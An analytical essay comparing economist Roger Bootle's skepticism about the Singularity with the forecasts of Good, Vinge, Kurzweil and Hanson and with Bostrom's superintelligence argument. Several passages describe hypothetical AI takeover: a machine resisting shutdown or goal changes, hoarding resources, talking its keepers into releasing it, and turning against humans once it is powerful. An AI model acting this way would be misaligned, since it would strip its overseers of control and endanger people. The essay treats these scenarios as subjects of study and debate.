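# Roger Bootle on the Singularity and superintelligence

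## The forecasts Bootle set out to answer, 1965 to 2019

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians, computer scientists and inventors have been forecasting it for more than half a century, some with hope and some with fear. In *The AI Economy*, the British economist Roger Bootle (2019) answered them from economic history and left the Singularity itself to an epilogue.

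Bootle came to AI late. He had been an Oxford don, a trainee banker at Citibank and group chief economist of HSBC, and had founded Capital Economics, a macroeconomics consultancy. He also wrote a newspaper column. In *The Death of Inflation* (1996) he disagreed with colleagues who expected prices to keep rising as they had since the war. He thought they expected this partly because their data went back only ten or fifteen years. He "didn't know much about" AI at first, as he told the podcast host Sean Pillot de Chenecey (2020), in *Capitalism vs. taking the long-term view*, but he saw a gap in the market. "Techies" were writing a great deal about economics, while hardly any economists were writing about AI. He said the techies "know no economics" and that in most cases it showed. He accepted that the pessimists among them might be right, but he wanted them to argue their case through economic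 history.

### From Good's machine to Vinge's deadline

The core argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had served on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Its successor could do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now means any feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Later writers mostly use the term "superintelligence" instead, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest.

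The argument leaves out two important quantities, how much each round of redesign gains and how long it takes. If the gains shrink quickly enough from round to round, the loop can keep running without ever producing a much more capable machine. Good thought designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

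Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name. John von Neumann had talked in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching a "singularity" in human history, though he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He predicted that people would have the means to create such an intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because he knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

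Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, an intimate link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. His confidence in the date rested largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He argued that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, they will create even more intelligent ones in even less time. This shortening makes the process a runaway. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of generations would take less than four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on).

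He expected symptoms along the way, including one in Bootle's field. Automation would replace higher and higher level jobs until the old prediction of true technological unemployment was fulfilled. He did not think governments could stop the process, since the economic and military advantage of each advance would tempt somebody to take it. He also thought that locking the machine up would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Human extinction was one possible result.

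Vinge described a world in which his forecast was wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people assume, or if the philosophical objections to machine minds are sound, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers, but no machine would ever develop a mind, and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

### Kurzweil's law

Vinge relied on a hardware trend but did little to explain it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had worked on text and speech recognition, offered an explanation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) and applied it to everything from the first cells to the World Wide Web. He argued that biological and technological evolution both use the methods produced at one stage to create the next. Progress is therefore exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each period rather than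 adding a constant amount. As computing gets cheaper, firms also spend more on improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any single method eventually reaches its limit, and Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But engineers then switch to another method, so computing as a whole continues its exponential growth even though progress in one technology may slow towards a ceiling (an S-curve).

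His best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The integrated circuit was the fifth computing method in the plot, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors.

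Kurzweil then moved from computing to technology in general, where the evidence is weaker. He held that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can reproduce this figure by crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The same method gives the twentieth century about twenty years. Both figures depend on the doubling, but nobody can measure "progress" the way one can measure the price of a calculation. Kurzweil measured it by the shrinking intervals between milestones such as writing, printing and the personal computer, which somebody has to select. Kurzweil (2005) replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that fifteen different lists of milestones show the same acceleration.

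He expected human-level AI by 2029, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do (often called artificial general intelligence). He would judge this by the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. He thought scientists would get there by scanning the brain and working out how it operates, with good software models by the mid-2020s. He expected the Singularity in about 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI, whereas Vinge had wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine.

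Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines in 2045. Robots the size of blood cells would sit in the capillaries of the brain and connect its neurons to computers, and the non-biological part of each mind would grow until it did most of the thinking. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his forecast that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold this way. On this view, AI cannot really displace humanity, because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". Kurzweil uses the word "Singularity" as a metaphor. He points out that exponential growth stays finite at every date, unlike a function such as 1/x, which goes to infinity as x approaches zero.

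In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. He reported that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. This was less than his law implied, since doubling every year for eighteen years would have given more than 260,000 times as much. His newer figure is a doubling about every sixteen months, so the rate of growth had fallen, although he had said it would keep rising.

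### What the law implied for economic growth

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil called his law "fundamentally an economic theory", a line that TCS Daily (2005) used as the epigraph to an essay on the book. He had made his most specific claims in 2001, when he wrote that nearly all economic models, including those of the US Federal Reserve, were "fundamentally flawed" because they took a linear view of history. He argued that the American economy could safely grow faster than the 3.5 per cent a year that policy makers treated as a limit, and that recessions would be shallow and short. He expected the underlying growth rate to double about every decade. If investors understood this, he argued, share prices ought to triple at once, adding $40 trillion to a market worth $20 trillion.

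Kurzweil used the word "linear" for official projections that assumed growth of 3.5 per cent a year for fifty years. But growth at a constant percentage rate is already exponential, and at 3.5 per cent it multiplies output more than fivefold over fifty years. His argument required the growth rate itself to keep rising, which is a far stronger claim. If the rate doubled each decade from 3.5 per cent in 2001, it would reach 7 per cent in 2011 and 14 per cent in 2021.

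The growth Kurzweil predicted did not happen. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a check by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, found that real growth exceeded 3.5 per cent in only two years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between them. Kurzweil argued in 2024 that official statistics miss most of the value of information products. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and counted for that much in the national accounts, while a vastly more powerful smartphone counts for a few hundred dollars. This has some merit as a defence of his theory, but his prediction was about measured growth, so it still failed. Bootle's complaint about techies had some basis, since FAI found that Kurzweil thanks a long list of scientists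 and business people in the two *Singularity* books but, as far as the paper's author could tell, no economists.

### Two kinds of opponent

Popular accounts usually treat three claims as one: that technological progress is exponential, that machines will eventually improve themselves, and that the result will endanger people. Someone can hold any one of them without the others. Human engineers built every machine on Kurzweil's chart, so exponential progress does not require machines that redesign themselves. Good's argument uses no trend data and would still apply after a century of stagnation, provided somebody eventually built the first ultraintelligent machine. An intelligence explosion could also turn out well or badly, which is why Good added his proviso about docility. Kurzweil quoted the same passage in 2005 but ended the quotation just before the proviso.

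Vinge held all three claims. Kurzweil holds the first two and is hopeful about the third, but he acknowledges the dangers. He wrote in 2005 that the Singularity would also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, and in 2024 that if humanity fails to meet the challenges "our very survival is in question". The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, published the same year, that a superintelligent machine could pursue goals at odds with human survival and be very hard to stop.

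Some of Bootle's opponents looked forward to the Singularity and others feared superintelligence, so a good argument against one group may not work against the other. Evidence that computing power will level off weakens Kurzweil's forecasts, because his dates depend on its continued growth. It weakens Bostrom's argument much less, because that requires only that somebody eventually builds a superintelligence, by any route and at any speed.

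Bootle leaves this quarrel out of most of *The AI Economy*. He opens the first chapter by writing that if any event in economic history deserves to count as a "singularity", it is the Industrial Revolution. Nine chapters then cover growth, employment and inflation, the jobs of the future, winners and losers, whether to tax and regulate robots, how to educate the young, and how to spread the proceeds. These questions make sense only in an economy where people still work and governments still govern, so the main text in effect assumes that no Singularity comes to dominate it. SPE's *The AI Economy*, a review from the Society of Professional Economists, similarly describes Bootle as leaning towards the view that AI is just another phase of industrial history. "The Singularity and beyond" follows the book's conclusion and takes up about ten pages. According to the review, Bootle uses it to consider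 the other possibility, that robots acquire human-level general intelligence and from then on develop outside human control.

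## The 2019 case against the forecasts: economic history and the limits of exponential growth

### The Industrial Revolution as a yardstick

Bootle calls the Industrial Revolution the "essential yardstick" for judging robots and AI. He measures it by world output per head, which hardly changed between 2000 BCE and the year 0 and then took eighteen centuries to double. By 1900 it was almost three and a half times its 1800 level, and by 2000 more than thirty times. These figures imply that growth averaged about 0.04 per cent a year in the eighteen centuries before 1800 and about 1.7 per cent a year in the two centuries after, more than forty times as fast.

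The figures come from the economist Brad DeLong, and Bootle warns that the early ones are "pretty dodgy". Robin Hanson (1998) explains in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that DeLong worked from population estimates, assuming that consumption per head stayed roughly constant for most of history. The flat part of Bootle's chart is therefore partly an assumption, although he adds that art, archaeology and written accounts also suggest that economic life changed little. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, uses DeLong's work to show an even starker break, with income per head doubling every 6,000 years before 1750 and every 50 years afterwards.

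This measure is a problem for Kurzweil, who measured progress by the shrinking intervals between inventions. Great inventions such as farming and the wheel barely show up in DeLong's series. Bootle offers four possible reasons and does not choose between them. Farming spread over thousands of years, so the gain in any one year was tiny. The workers it released had little other productive work, and many became temple attendants, pyramid builders or servants. Ancient societies also saved too little to pay for new tools. Finally, population grew and absorbed most of the extra output. In the sixteenth century world output grew by about 0.3 per cent a year and population by 0.2 per cent, which left almost nothing for higher incomes. Bootle thinks all four bear on AI. If he is right, inventions could arrive ever faster without making people richer at the same pace.

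He also uses history to warn the pessimists. In 1798 the clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus argued that population would always outrun the food supply and be cut back by famine, disease and vice. Output per head in the UK has since risen by more than 1,300 per cent. Bootle tells authors who dwell on the horrors of a robot future that they can be as gloomy as they like, but they "had better be right" if they want to keep their reputations.

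Malthus is an odd choice for this purpose, because his theory fitted most of the history before him, and Bootle's own point about population absorbing the gains is Malthusian. Malthus went wrong because he expected an old pattern to continue just as it was breaking down. An economist in 1750 who insisted on evidence from economic history would have found no precedent for two centuries of rapid growth, and would have been wrong to rule it out.

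### Why this time might be different

In a January 2020 interview with Pillot de Chenecey, Bootle said that machines had been making whole skills redundant for 200 years, yet employment and living standards had risen as new jobs replaced the old ones. The pessimists therefore had to explain "why is this different this time?", and he did not think it was. Bootle (2019), in *Don't Fear the Robots*, had already pointed out that people have been predicting the "Death of Work" since the Industrial Revolution. Over that period, average working hours have fallen and real incomes have risen.

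The same history is less reassuring for people living through the change. In *Industrial Revolution's record brings no comfort* (The Japan Times, 2017), the economist Tyler Cowen noted that British consumption per head rose by only about 22 per cent between 1760 and 1831. That is less than 0.3 per cent a year for 71 years, longer than most working lives. Cowen thought this time would probably be no different, and he saw that as the reason to worry. Bootle accepts that ordinary people waited decades for any gain.

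Looms and tractors replaced particular skills, and the workers they displaced could move to jobs that no machine could do. The bigger problem with the argument is that human-level AI could, by definition, do the intellectual part of the new jobs too. Two centuries of machines replacing particular skills are good evidence about the next machine of that kind, but little evidence about one that replaces thinking in general.

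Bootle's answer to this is that people will always have some comparative advantage "unless and until robots can produce and reproduce themselves costlessly". Calum Chace, a writer on AI whom Bootle counts among the "AI visionaries", quoted this in his October 2019 review of the book for Forbes. Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up to do a job. Suppose that in an hour a robot can make 100 designs or cook 10 meals, while a person can make one design or cook one meal. The robot is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for every meal, while the person gives up only one. As long as robots are scarce, it makes sense for robots to design and people to cook.

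This protects jobs but not wages. If an hour of robot time costs $5, a robot's labour on one meal costs 50 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to cook. The wage falls further as robots get cheaper. Bootle admits that pay "might be appallingly low" and that the state might have to step in. He relies more on areas where he thinks people are simply better than machines, such as manual dexterity, creativity and emotional intelligence. But his case then depends on a forecast of what machines will be unable to do, which the economic history of past machines cannot settle.

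Economic history can also support the forecasts. Hanson took DeLong's series, with some changes to the prehistoric population figures, and modelled it as three periods of steady exponential growth. In his model, world output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, so each period grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. He calculated that if another jump of similar size is possible, it could come within a century and leave the economy doubling every two weeks or so. He later suggested in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that human-level machine intelligence could cause the jump. Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as the latest in a series of jumps, while Bootle starts from the same data but treats it as the one great exception.

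Two or three jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and the fit to recent decades is poor. Hanson acknowledged that output was then doubling only about every 15 years, and said this was because the move to the industrial rate was still under way. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that simply extrapolating the long-run data implies enormous increases in growth, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the trend. A smoother version of the idea is that the growth rate itself tended to rise from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* calls this the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. Hanson fitted a curve of this type, and it implied infinite output in 2004.

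The best modern evidence for Bootle comes from the United States. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the economist Charles Jones's observation that American income per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. In that time Americans adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the semiconductor, and none of them permanently raised the rate. This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that growth must speed up, but weaker evidence about human-level AI, because people were still doing the inventing throughout the period.

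That difference allows the sort of answer Bootle asked for. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more output, and more output could feed more people. The loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machines that could do research would restore it, since a growing economy could spend part of its output on building more of them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that some economists expect AI to transform productivity in the coming decades, especially if it reaches human level. The loop gives an economic reason why the effect of such machines might differ from that of a loom, though it doesn't show that anyone will build them.

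Fisher and Severini nevertheless agree with Bootle that the burden of proof is on the forecasters. They argue that anyone who forecasts a transformation has to defend three claims: that a machine can be intelligent, that historical patterns will persist over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil needs all three to hold on schedule. Someone who says only that the danger is real enough to prepare for has to defend much less, and Bootle comes close to granting that much when he allows that the pessimists "may be right".

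### Exponential growth and the S-curve

Bootle also objects to extrapolation itself. According to Chace, he dismisses exponential growth, arguing that it always collapses into an S-curve. He complains that people call an observed trend a "law" and then make assertions that "rest on flimsy, if not nonexistent foundations".

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

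Here N₀ is the starting level, K is the ceiling, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time when the level is still far below the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. The curve reaches half its ceiling when t = T × log₂(K/N₀ − 1). With an initial doubling time of two years, it gets there after about 20 years if the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, and after about 40 years if the ceiling is a million times the starting level.

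| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After ten years the three curves are almost identical, and any measurement error would hide the difference. After twenty years, one of them has lost half its height. So a long run of doublings does not show that doubling will continue for the next ten years. In *The AI Bottle*, Toback (2026) uses physicist Albert Bartlett's illustration of bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At five minutes to noon, the bottle is still 97 per cent empty.

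Chace called the objection an "Aunt Sally", a British term for a straw man. He replied that everyone knows exponential growth eventually turns into an S-curve, and that the question is how long that takes. He gave the example of the human body, whose roughly 27 trillion cells he said take 46 rounds of division to produce. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had gone through only 36 doublings in 54 years.

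The comparison shows that a physical process can double more than forty times, but not that chips can, because bodies and chips have different limits to growth. Cell division in the body also levels off. Chace's count of 36 doublings is debatable too, since it assumes one every eighteen months. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, which is 21 doublings, or about one every two years.

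Chace said he knew of nobody writing about Moore's law who mistook it for a law of physics. That is a fair defence of Moore's law, but Kurzweil meant much more by his law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini point out, he traces it back to the beginning of the universe and describes the Singularity as humanity's destiny. They also describe an earlier "Law of Acceleration" by the American historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Bootle's complaint about laws therefore applies to claims like these, but less widely than he seems to have thought.

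Chace pointed out that Bootle had mistaken the technology writer Kevin Kelly, a prominent critic of the Singularity, for a believer in it. The mistake has no bearing on whether exponential growth ends, but it suggests that Bootle hadn't read the forecasters closely enough.

Kurzweil's law allows for S-curves in single technologies, since he expects a new method to take over from each old one. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis, who specialises in fitting S-curves, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one big S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and wrongly expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis misjudged this limit even though a percentage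 has an obvious maximum, and nobody knows the maximum for technology as a whole.

There is good evidence that exponential growth is slowing, at least for silicon chips. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, and *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that the smallest transistors measure about 0.3 nanometres. By 2014, keeping transistor counts doubling at the same rate took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Across the economy, according to Fisher and Severini, the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. The number of human researchers cannot keep doubling every 13 years to compensate, so growth that depends on them should eventually slow. Good's self-improving machine would escape this particular limit because it could do the research itself.

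Growth can also stop well short of any physical limit. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist who had run a large laboratory at MIT, used to show sponsors how the memory in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once a device could hold a person's whole music collection, customers stopped paying for more memory.

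Brooks also objected that progress in AI may never have been exponential, which does more damage to the forecasts than the S-curve. Deep learning, the method behind the field's recent success, took thirty years to develop and then improved results suddenly, and he saw no reason to expect further jumps at regular intervals. AI companies have since relied on what they call "scaling laws", which relate the size of a model to its performance. These give them more to extrapolate from than Brooks had in 2017, but they are observed regularities too. In Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025), the open question is much as Chace had described it, namely how many doublings are left before AI reaches a limit, which might be the supply of power and water.

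Bootle's objection still counts against precise dates such as Kurzweil's, because no one can tell from the early part of a curve how long growth will continue. But it does not show that superintelligence is impossible, because growth could level off far above human ability. To rule superintelligence out, Bootle would have to show that growth will stop at or near the human level, which does not follow from the fact that all exponential growth eventually ends.

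## The 2019 case against runaway machines, compared with Bostrom's

S-curves cannot rule out superintelligence, so in his epilogue Bootle relies more on the difference between people and machines. The reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists summarises the epilogue without quoting it, so some of the emphasis may be the reviewer's.

According to this summary, Bootle asks what would happen if robots reached the point where they could develop without human help. He thinks the economic results would probably be bleak and the ethical questions very complicated, and the prospect worries him even though he is a born optimist. But he does not think a takeover is inevitable, since people feel as well as think, and it is hard to imagine robots becoming conscious. Even if machines could eventually match people, he expects this to take so long that nuclear war, climate change or an asteroid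 would be much more likely to destroy humanity first. The reviewer still leaned towards the pessimists, but took some comfort from the economists Bootle had consulted.

Bootle's tone towards people who worry about runaway machines varies. A reader on Goodreads quotes him as writing that he is "hardly in a position to disparage" prospects that Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees have taken seriously. Yet Chace reports that the book blames Hawking, Rees, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Bill Gates for "fetid speculation". Bostrom is not on Chace's list, so a comparison has to set his premises beside Bootle's rather than follow an exchange between them. The comparison is still fair, since Fisher and Severini note that Musk and Gates both endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

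### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom set out the first half of his argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), two years before his book appeared. The argument begins with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. According to a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the book defends this thesis in much the same way as the paper.

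Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might therefore have no final goal except to calculate more digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

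Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily realise that counting sand is pointless or that harming people is wrong. He points to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not depend on it. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging to have all his pain on Tuesdays.

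The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. Even a machine that counts sand could be dangerous because of what Bostrom calls "instrumental convergence": agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek many of the same things along the way. The pi machine would calculate fewer digits if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, so it has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own existence, and to keep its goal. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate faster. A modest goal may not remove the problem, because a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its count.

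Bostrom argues that unlimited expansion makes sense only if more resources are easy to get, and that a machine with rivals of similar power may find that it isn't worthwhile. A machine may also cooperate with people for as long as this serves its goal. But if a machine calculating pi came to expect that it could produce more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". A machine's good conduct while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is powerful.

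In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds an account of how quickly a machine could become that powerful. He calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff", and describes its speed with a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it. R is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to get an improvement from a given amount of effort. While people do the work, O depends on their number and budget. Once the system does most of the work itself, O rises with I, which is Good's feedback loop. How intelligence then grows depends on R. The table below assumes that O is proportional to I and that intelligence initially grows 10 per cent a year.

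| Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| Stays the same | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Doubles | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |

If recalcitrance keeps halving, any number of doublings will fit into ten years, as in the runaway that Vinge described. If recalcitrance keeps doubling, the machine keeps improving itself, but only by the same amount each year.

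Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He does not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thinks digital minds have large advantages over brains. People can copy and edit digital minds and give them more memory, and transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

A fast takeoff could give one system what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way against everybody else. If a machine went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, rivals and governments would have no time to respond. An online essay, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, identifies the speed of takeoff as Bostrom's main argument that one system could gain this advantage. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects might reach a similar level together, and people would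 have longer to notice and correct misbehaviour.

An economist could seriously weaken the argument here. Nobody has a unit for measuring I, so nobody can measure R either, and the equation helps frame the question but doesn't answer it. The falling productivity of human research suggests that recalcitrance tends to rise. Fisher and Severini also describe economists' work on bottlenecks, in which slow innovation in one sector holds back the sectors that depend on it. A machine that could rewrite its own software in an afternoon might still have to wait for somebody to build a chip factory. Such delays would make a sudden takeover by one system less likely, although the claims about goals and resources would still apply to a machine that took decades to become powerful. Bootle was well placed to argue this, but the review of his epilogue mentions no such argument.

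### Consciousness and capability

In his 2019 article, Bootle wrote that AI will never match the flexibility, intuition and creativity of the human mind, because the mind is "far more than a complex, powerful computer". He returned to the point in a 2022 magazine piece, *The Economist Roger Bootle*, where he recalled quoting someone in his book who called the brain a computer that "happens to be made of meat". He thought this "fundamentally wrong", because people use instinct and make "great jumps" that a computer cannot.

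Bootle rejects a comparison between brains and machines that has a long history. O'Connor (2026) recounts in a newspaper column that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used to call people "meat machines", and that an analogy from before the computer era made the brain an "enchanted loom". This history gives Bootle some support, because if people tend to describe the brain in terms of the machines they know, comparing it to a computer may prove no more accurate than comparing it to a loom.

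Bootle conflates three claims: that brains do not work like computers, that computers cannot be conscious, and that computers cannot do what brains do. Only a limit on what computers can do would stop them from becoming dangerous, and the first two claims do not establish one.

In his best-known argument against machine understanding, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for matching Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if he was right, the room shows that a system could give good answers without understanding them.

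Bostrom's argument requires a machine that can predict, plan and pursue a goal, whether or not it feels anything. Vinding's *Consciousness* quotes an earlier definition in which Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences. *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (Wood, 2025) gives a similar answer to another sceptic, Adam Becker. Wood, who has written a book about the Singularity, calls consciousness "beside the point" and thinks the important question is whether AI can observe, predict, plan interventions and learn from the results. He compares Becker to a chimpanzee who assures the others that they will stay in control because they are better than humans at various things.

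Wood also points out that developers can now build capable AI without first understanding the brain, since they train these systems instead of specifying them in detail. Bootle's view of the brain is therefore a bigger problem for Kurzweil, who expected brain scans to lead to human-level AI.

A lack of feeling is not reassuring in itself either. Compassion is one reason people refrain from harming each other, and an unconscious machine would not have it.

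Bootle could reply that capability depends on consciousness, so machines without it would stop advancing. Bostrom's definition, which Vinding quotes, requires a superintelligence to surpass people in "general wisdom and social skills". Bootle might argue that nobody becomes wise without having felt grief, fear or affection, so an unconscious machine could never meet that definition. One of his favourite questions from his student days at Oxford was "Was the Black Death a good thing?" According to Chace, Bootle cannot imagine any AI adequately assessing the possible answers. The plague made labour scarce and so helped to raise survivors' wages, but weighing that against the deaths may require knowing what it is like to lose somebody.

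The philosopher David Pearce defends a related view in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020). He holds that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have to master the subjective side of the mind as well as the formal side. On this view, a machine that had never felt anything would be ignorant of a whole area of reality, even if it were very good at mathematics.

Chace's counterexample is the famous move 37 that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chace counts the move as one of many proofs that a machine can be creative without "a shred of consciousness". It is good evidence against any general rule that creativity requires feeling, but the question about the Black Death, unlike Go, has no fixed rules or definite winner.

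The reply has some force on questions of value, but much less on the abilities that make Bostrom's machine dangerous. The pi machine could fail Bootle's Oxford question and still be extremely good at acquiring computers. To get what it needs from people, it would have to predict how they behave when they are afraid or grieving, but it would not have to share those feelings.

### Frankenstein and the appetite for disaster

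In his 2020 interview with Pillot de Chenecey, Bootle also tried to explain why people fear AI. He compared Western ideas about robots to the Frankenstein story, in which people invent something that takes over and turns nasty. He said that Japanese cartoons, films and books have long treated robots as helpers. He also thought that many people in modern society want to believe in disasters, though he admitted he did not know why.

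This may help explain why fears of AI spread so easily, but it doesn't show whether they are justified. People can be right about a danger even if they first heard of it in a horror story. The same reasoning would count against optimists, since Japanese audiences who like robots may have learned to like them from cartoons.

Bostrom's machine also differs from Frankenstein's monster in that it doesn't resent its makers. They are just in the way of its goal or made of material it can use. Bostrom warns against imagining machines with human passions. He quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. Yudkowsky pointed out that a giant bug would have no reason to find a woman attractive. Bostrom and Bootle agree that machines need not be like people. Bootle finds this comforting because he thinks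 it leaves people with an advantage. Bostrom thinks it means that a very capable machine might have goals that include nothing people value.

### Would something else destroy humanity first?

The claim about rival catastrophes is hard to reconcile with Bootle's remarks on disasters. In the 2020 interview he called climate disaster only the latest in a series of possible disasters, and said that fears of AI should be seen in the same light. He added that he was not going to argue against it. But if he thinks people are too ready to believe in disasters, he cannot rely on one to arrive before the machines do. He has stronger grounds for worrying about nuclear war. His book mentions Stanislav Petrov, who, in Chace's account, saved the world by declaring a report of incoming American nuclear weapons a false alarm.

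In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of these risks would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million. His figure for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, was about 1 in 10, which is about fifty times the other three combined.

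These figures also show how distant AI would have to be for Bootle to be right. Together, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids come to about 0.2 per cent a century. If that stayed constant, the chance of surviving all three for n centuries would be roughly 0.998ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 35,000 years. If the true risks were ten times as high, it would still take about 3,400 years. Adding engineered pandemics, which Ord put at 1 in 30, to his original figures reduces it to about 1,900 years. Bootle would therefore need some reason to expect AI to take thousands of years, when less than three centuries have passed since the Industrial Revolution.

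Ord's figures are judgements, though the asteroid estimate has some basis in data, because astronomers can count large asteroids and geologists can date craters. There is no comparable record for AI takeovers, and anyone who puts the risk at 1 in 10 has already accepted a good deal of Bostrom's reasoning. Ord is also not entirely independent of Bostrom, who thanks him for comments on the 2012 paper. Still, a sceptic would have to cut Ord's AI estimate about fiftyfold to match the risks that Bootle named.

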